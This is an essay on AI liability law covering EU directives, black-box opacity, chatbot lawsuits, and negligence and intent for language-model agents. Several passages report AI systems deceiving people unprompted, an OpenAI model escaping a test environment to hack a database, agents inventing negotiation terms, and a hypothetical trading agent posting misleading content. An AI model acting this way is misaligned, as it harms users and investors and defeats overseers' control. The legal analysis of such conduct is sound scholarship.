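Under Article 3 of the proposal, an injured person with a plausible claim could ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category defined in the EU's AI Act that includes many medical and law enforcement uses. If a defendant in a damages case disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

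Article 4 dealt with causation. The claimant had to establish the defendant's fault, show that the system's output (or its failure to produce one) had led to the damage, and persuade the court that the fault had probably influenced the output. The court would then presume this influence unless the defendant disproved it. The presumption addressed the link that a black box hides, between the defendant's fault and the system's output. Outside the high-risk category, it applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

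Cvetković explains the limits with an example from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker. A bank's facial recognition system misidentifies Ms. Smith as a robbery suspect, and she suffers heavy losses when her assets are frozen. The developer and the bank both knew that the training data had too few examples of one gender. Ms. Smith could have requested evidence from both companies, but even if they complied, she would still have had to prove that using such data was a breach of duty, probably with expensive experts.

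The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof because it feared that higher liability risks would hamper innovation. It left strict liability for a later review. In 2025 it withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The directive that takes effect in December 2026

The EU adopted the other proposal in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without fault for certain kinds of damage, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

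Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can also require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity and shows that the defect or link is likely. According to the directive's preamble, claimants in AI cases don't have to explain how the system's characteristics make proof harder.

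These presumptions differ from Bathaee's burden shifting in how much the injured party must show first:

| Rule | What the injured party shows | What the other side must then disprove or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bathaee's rule for opaque systems that run on their own | That the claim depends on the reasons for a decision | The user must prove that the decision was justified |
| AI Liability Directive, Article 4 (withdrawn) | Fault, its probable influence on the output, and damage from the output | The defendant must disprove the link between fault and output |
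| Product Liability Directive, Article 10(4) | Excessive difficulty of proof, and a likely defect or causal link | The defendant must disprove the defect, the causal link or both |

Bathaee would change the legal test itself, whereas the EU kept the usual elements of a claim and made them easier to prove. The EU's approach has a practical advantage, because a court can decide whether the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the claim without classifying the system as a strong or weak black box. But that standard is vague, and Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive.

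A version of Bathaee's foreseeability problem remains in the development risk defense, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An AI company might raise this defense for an unexpected output. But the defense concerns whether the defect was discoverable, so a company that knew its model sometimes gave dangerous advice could not rely on its failure to predict one particular answer. Countries can exclude the defense, and Finland will continue to do so.

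The directive would not help Ms. Smith or the investors in Bathaee's trading example, because it does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. The withdrawn directive would have covered any type of damage, so its withdrawal matters most in cases of purely financial loss.

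EU countries must write the new rules into national law by December 9, 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8. Older products remain under the old law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4. The delay matters because a victim generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company.

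### What the presumptions leave out

Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a scholar of EU law, has criticized both directives for relying on disclosure and presumptions when claimants also need explanations after the event. This gap matters because a defendant can rebut a presumption. If a company's expert testifies that the training data had nothing to do with an accident, a claimant with thousands of pages of records but no explanation of the system's behavior may be unable to respond. A tool such as Deeks's surrogate model might help, but neither directive guarantees one.

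The AI Act fills only part of this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organization that used certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affected them. This right is more useful to a rejected loan applicant than to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The EU's data protection law may also require explanations of fully automated decisions, though Deeks notes that its requirements are unclear.

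American law has similar difficulties. In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) found that similar principles govern medical injury claims in the United States and the EU, and suggested that American lawmakers could learn from the European proposals. The presumptions are probably the more useful part to borrow, since American litigants can already demand extensive evidence from each other before trial.

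European politicians are still arguing about the withdrawn directive. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules, Stanciuc reports. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation, because, as the Commission argued in 2022, safety rules reduce risks but don't eliminate them, and liability rules are for the harm that still occurs.

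The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development too. The Product Liability Directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service, so it may not cover an AI agent that causes damage during a test before release.

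## How the thesis holds up for large language models

Bathaee wrote about systems with one task each, such as appraising houses or trading stocks. Much of the current debate concerns large language models, which are trained first on huge quantities of text and can hold conversations, write code and carry out long tasks as agents. Bathaee assumed in 2018 that nobody could fully explain how an advanced system reached its decisions. That assumption has held up better than Bathaee's assumption that the system's maker could not foresee what it would do.

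### Reading the neurons

Bathaee held that no single neuron contains a distinct part of a network's reasoning, and that networks would become less transparent as they grew. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of "features" from the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of activity corresponding to a recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. It can be spread across many neurons, so the work does not refute Bathaee's point about single neurons, but it shows that people can identify some parts of what a network computes.

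Identifying a model's features is not enough to explain its decisions. An expert might know that one feature responds to falling prices and another to rumors, but still be unable to explain why the model sold a stock, because the explanation depends on the way many such features combine. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane accepts that this kind of research has a long way to go before it fully explains how models behave.

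Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), call opacity a structural feature of these systems and suggest that it has grown as models have become more powerful. Such growth would confirm Bathaee's forecast, but they do not measure it.

Such research would also be difficult to use as evidence. In an American federal court, a judge must find an expert's method reliable before a jury can hear the testimony, and judges usually consider the method's error rate. Rane describes an early technique, the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. The highlighted areas seemed to match the objects a person would look for, but critics found that even untrained models gave similar results. An expert who testified that a model was planning to mislead investors would therefore have to show that the method detects such plans and how often it is wrong.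 A less certain finding might still support other evidence. But the expert would also need access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has.

Changing the inputs is a simpler method, and it makes a language model a weak black box for many purposes. Suppose the investment fund in Bathaee's example used a language model and kept a copy of the model and everything it had read. An expert could remove the company's lie about its research project and run the model again. Rane points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so one rerun would prove little. But if the model bought the stock in 700 of 1,000 runs with the lie and 200 of 1,000 without it, the fund would have good evidence of reliance.

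Rerunning the model works less well for an agent that made thousands of trades in a market that reacted to them, because nobody can rerun the market. The same model may therefore be a weak black box if the question is whether one document mattered, and close to a strong one if the question is what strategy it followed over an afternoon of trading. A court would do better to ask how opaque the system is on the point in dispute than to classify the whole system, as Bathaee's sliding scale does.

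### What developers know before release

Bathaee's argument about foreseeability assumed that makers know little about what their systems will do. But developers of language models now test them for dangerous behavior and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one from February 2025 in which OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had reached that point. The company could not know who might misuse the model or exactly what it would write, but it could hardly claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

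The same is true of fraud. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model working as an assistant at a simulated company deceived people, although nobody had told it to or put it under pressure.

Rane proposes a general rule that responsibility should depend on how each party acted on what it knew, or should have known, about a system's tendencies. Ordinary people can't predict how AI will fail, because it makes mistakes that people would not. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, stocked tungsten cubes when the company had it run an office vending machine. Developers could learn much more about these tendencies, but have little incentive to look for or disclose them.

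Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than people and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with detailed published tests, independent testing on realistic uses, and data and code that others can check. Each new use of the system would need a fresh review.

The main developers do publish such tests in their system cards, so Rane overstates the problem by claiming that they publish none. The proposal still has a point, because developers choose most of what goes into the cards. The second presumption is harder to defend. The hospital in Selbst's example would begin at a disadvantage for using a tool that halved its diagnostic errors, while a hospital that kept the higher error rate would not.

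Ramakrishnan worries instead that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A system card that warns of a danger also proves that the company knew about it. Rane's answer would be to count publication in the developer's favor. Gervais and Nay would make ignorance less attractive, because a court could treat a deliberate failure to test an opaque system as evidence that the company was aware of the risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can fully solve the problem, and wants a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent parties checking the work.

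Records made after release can matter as much as tests, if the injured party can get them. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot software. According to Rane, Tesla long said it did not have the data that would show the cause, until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered it. The plaintiffs won a $329 million jury verdict.

### Two lawsuits over chatbots

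*Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot. According to the complaint, as Gervais and Nay summarize it, the company had designed the chatbot to encourage prolonged conversation, and it failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The claims included negligence and product liability.

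The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool for creative expression and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on those grounds and allowed product liability claims to go forward. Gervais and Nay emphasize the court's attention to design and to the foreseeable risk that users would become emotionally dependent. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with four related ones, as Ramakrishnan notes, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

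In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged an underage user to kill himself. As in *Garcia*, a court can examine the conversations without knowing how the network produced them. The main legal questions are what care the company owed the user and whether it met that duty. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

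Neither case depends mainly on opacity. An expert could rerun a chatbot with better safeguards and see how its replies changed. Causation may still be difficult to prove, largely because the expert could not establish what the boy who died would have done after reading the new replies.

These cases are unusually favorable to Bathaee's critics because the harmful conduct consists of words anyone can read. They also involve claims of carelessness and defective design, so they don't test his argument about intent.

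### Negligence without an explanation

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the main basis of liability for developers of these models. Strict liability could lead them to withhold useful capabilities, since they would pay for the harm but could not charge for all the benefits others receive. Product liability may not apply when a company uses a model internally, gives it away or fails to stop thieves from copying it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Negligence law can cover such an accident even though nobody had sold the model.

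Victims would still have to prove that the developer was negligent. Proving this is expensive when the developer controls the technical information and many independent experts used to work for the leading companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction alone. The rule resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer negligence from the kind of accident. The jury could still find for the developer, but a stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

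A court could define a malfunction in several ways:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- It violated clear expectations of safety.
- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions for it.

This is a practical answer to opacity, because the jury would not need to know why the model malfunctioned. The victim would still have to prove injury and causation, and the approach works best when the behavior is flagrant. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide has clearly malfunctioned, but a trading program that retweets a news article may not have. Traders also commonly place and cancel orders, and only their intent makes this spoofing. Asking whether the conduct would be a crime if a person did it therefore brings back the question of intent.

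Ramakrishnan also proposes a new duty of care, because negligence law usually does not cover purely financial losses. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. The new duty would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that act in ways that would be fraud if a person did the same.

The best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court in 2023 allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from his past behavior that he might do so. Bathaee drew on the same body of law for his sliding scale. A developer whose tests reveal deception by its model is in a similar position, although courts would have to extend the rule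 from employees to software.

### Inferring intent from behavior

Ayres and Balkin would avoid the question of intent by holding people to objective standards. Gervais and Nay would keep it, but treat intent as a tool for assigning responsibility instead of a fact about a mind. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations. Gervais and Nay suggest that a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people behind it responsible. The court would consider five factors:

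- how much the system does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how opaque it is;
- how risky the setting is.

They ran two experiments to support this approach. In one, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced missing files, permission errors and other failures. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The agents often invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

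The first experiment doesn't show much about intent to cause harm, since the agent was pursuing a goal that people had given it. The negotiation experiment is more relevant, because nobody had told the agents to deceive each other. It is mainly useful as evidence of foreseeability. A company that knows its agents bluff in negotiations can't easily claim to be surprised when one misleads a customer. Gervais and Nay make a similar argument about recklessness in criminal law, which requires a person to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They do not propose to treat the machine as guilty.

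Gervais and Nay's treatment of opacity is less convincing. They would let courts draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against the defendant, when a company cannot explain a system it controls. Courts commonly draw such inferences against a party that destroys or withholds evidence, but a company that can't explain its model because nobody can is not hiding anything. If opacity is structural, as they believe, the inference would be available in almost every case, and the result could be close to strict liability. It would be fairer to draw the inference when a company failed to keep logs or run tests that it reasonably could have.

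Gervais and Nay do not cite Bathaee. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) cite him in a note in *Operational Agency* for the point that opacity makes foreseeability and causation hard to establish. They also use a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for their intent, its predictions as a proxy for their foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for their reasonable care.

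Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, cite Bathaee five times, always alongside other works, for general points such as the difficulty of assigning responsibility when no person chose each step. They do not discuss his argument. Their own contribution is a proposed test that scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities and takes the average:

Score = (purpose + foresight + volition + temporal commitment + coherence) / 5

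The method averages a system's scores for purpose, foresight, coherence, volition (acting without a prompt) and temporal commitment (sticking to a plan over time). The average places the system in one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would need closer oversight. The method has not yet been tested, and an average can hide important differences. A system that scores 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence but 0 for the other two gets 2.4, the same as one that scores 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, even though only the second ever acts without a prompt. The score also leaves out transparency and human supervision, the two variables in Bathaee's sliding scale.

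### Hypothetical: the trading program as a language-model agent

Suppose the maker of Bathaee's trading program rebuilds it as a language-model agent with the same goal and access, including a social media account. The software logs everything the agent reads, each order and post, and the reasoning it writes before acting. On six of the 200 trading days simulated before launch, the agent posts something misleading about a stock it owns. The maker launches it without restricting its posts. A stock crashes, the agent profits, and investors sue for fraud.

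The logs would show which posts came before which trades, what the agent had read and how quickly it cancelled its orders. The maker would find it hard to deny that misleading posts were foreseeable, because at the rate seen in the simulations it could expect them on seven or eight days in a year of 250 trading days.

Intent would depend on what the maker knew. Suppose the agent wrote, "Sharing this story should lift the price before we sell." If the maker read that and let the agent continue, the investors would have strong evidence of his state of mind. They might not have to prove that he wanted the price to move, because federal appeals courts generally accept a severe form of recklessness as scienter in securities fraud cases. If he never opened the logs, the case would be harder, since he might have avoided them deliberately or just been careless with thousands of pages of text. A California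 law bars defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but that would not prove scienter.

The agent's written reasoning might also misstate why it acted. Rane warns that models can give persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers. The main study behind that warning predates the current generation of models, so a court would need evidence about the particular model. An incriminating sentence might not describe what drove the trade, and a harmless one, such as "sharing relevant news with followers," might hide a strategy.

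An expert could test the explanation by running copies of the agent in a simulated market with posting disabled. If the copies stopped buying the stocks the agent usually posted about, the posts were probably part of its strategy. If their trades stayed the same, the sentence about lifting the price would be weaker evidence. Examining the model's internal features might be another check, though there are doubts about how reliable such methods are.

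The investors would still have to connect the posts to the crash, because the logs of the agent's actions don't show why thousands of other traders sold.
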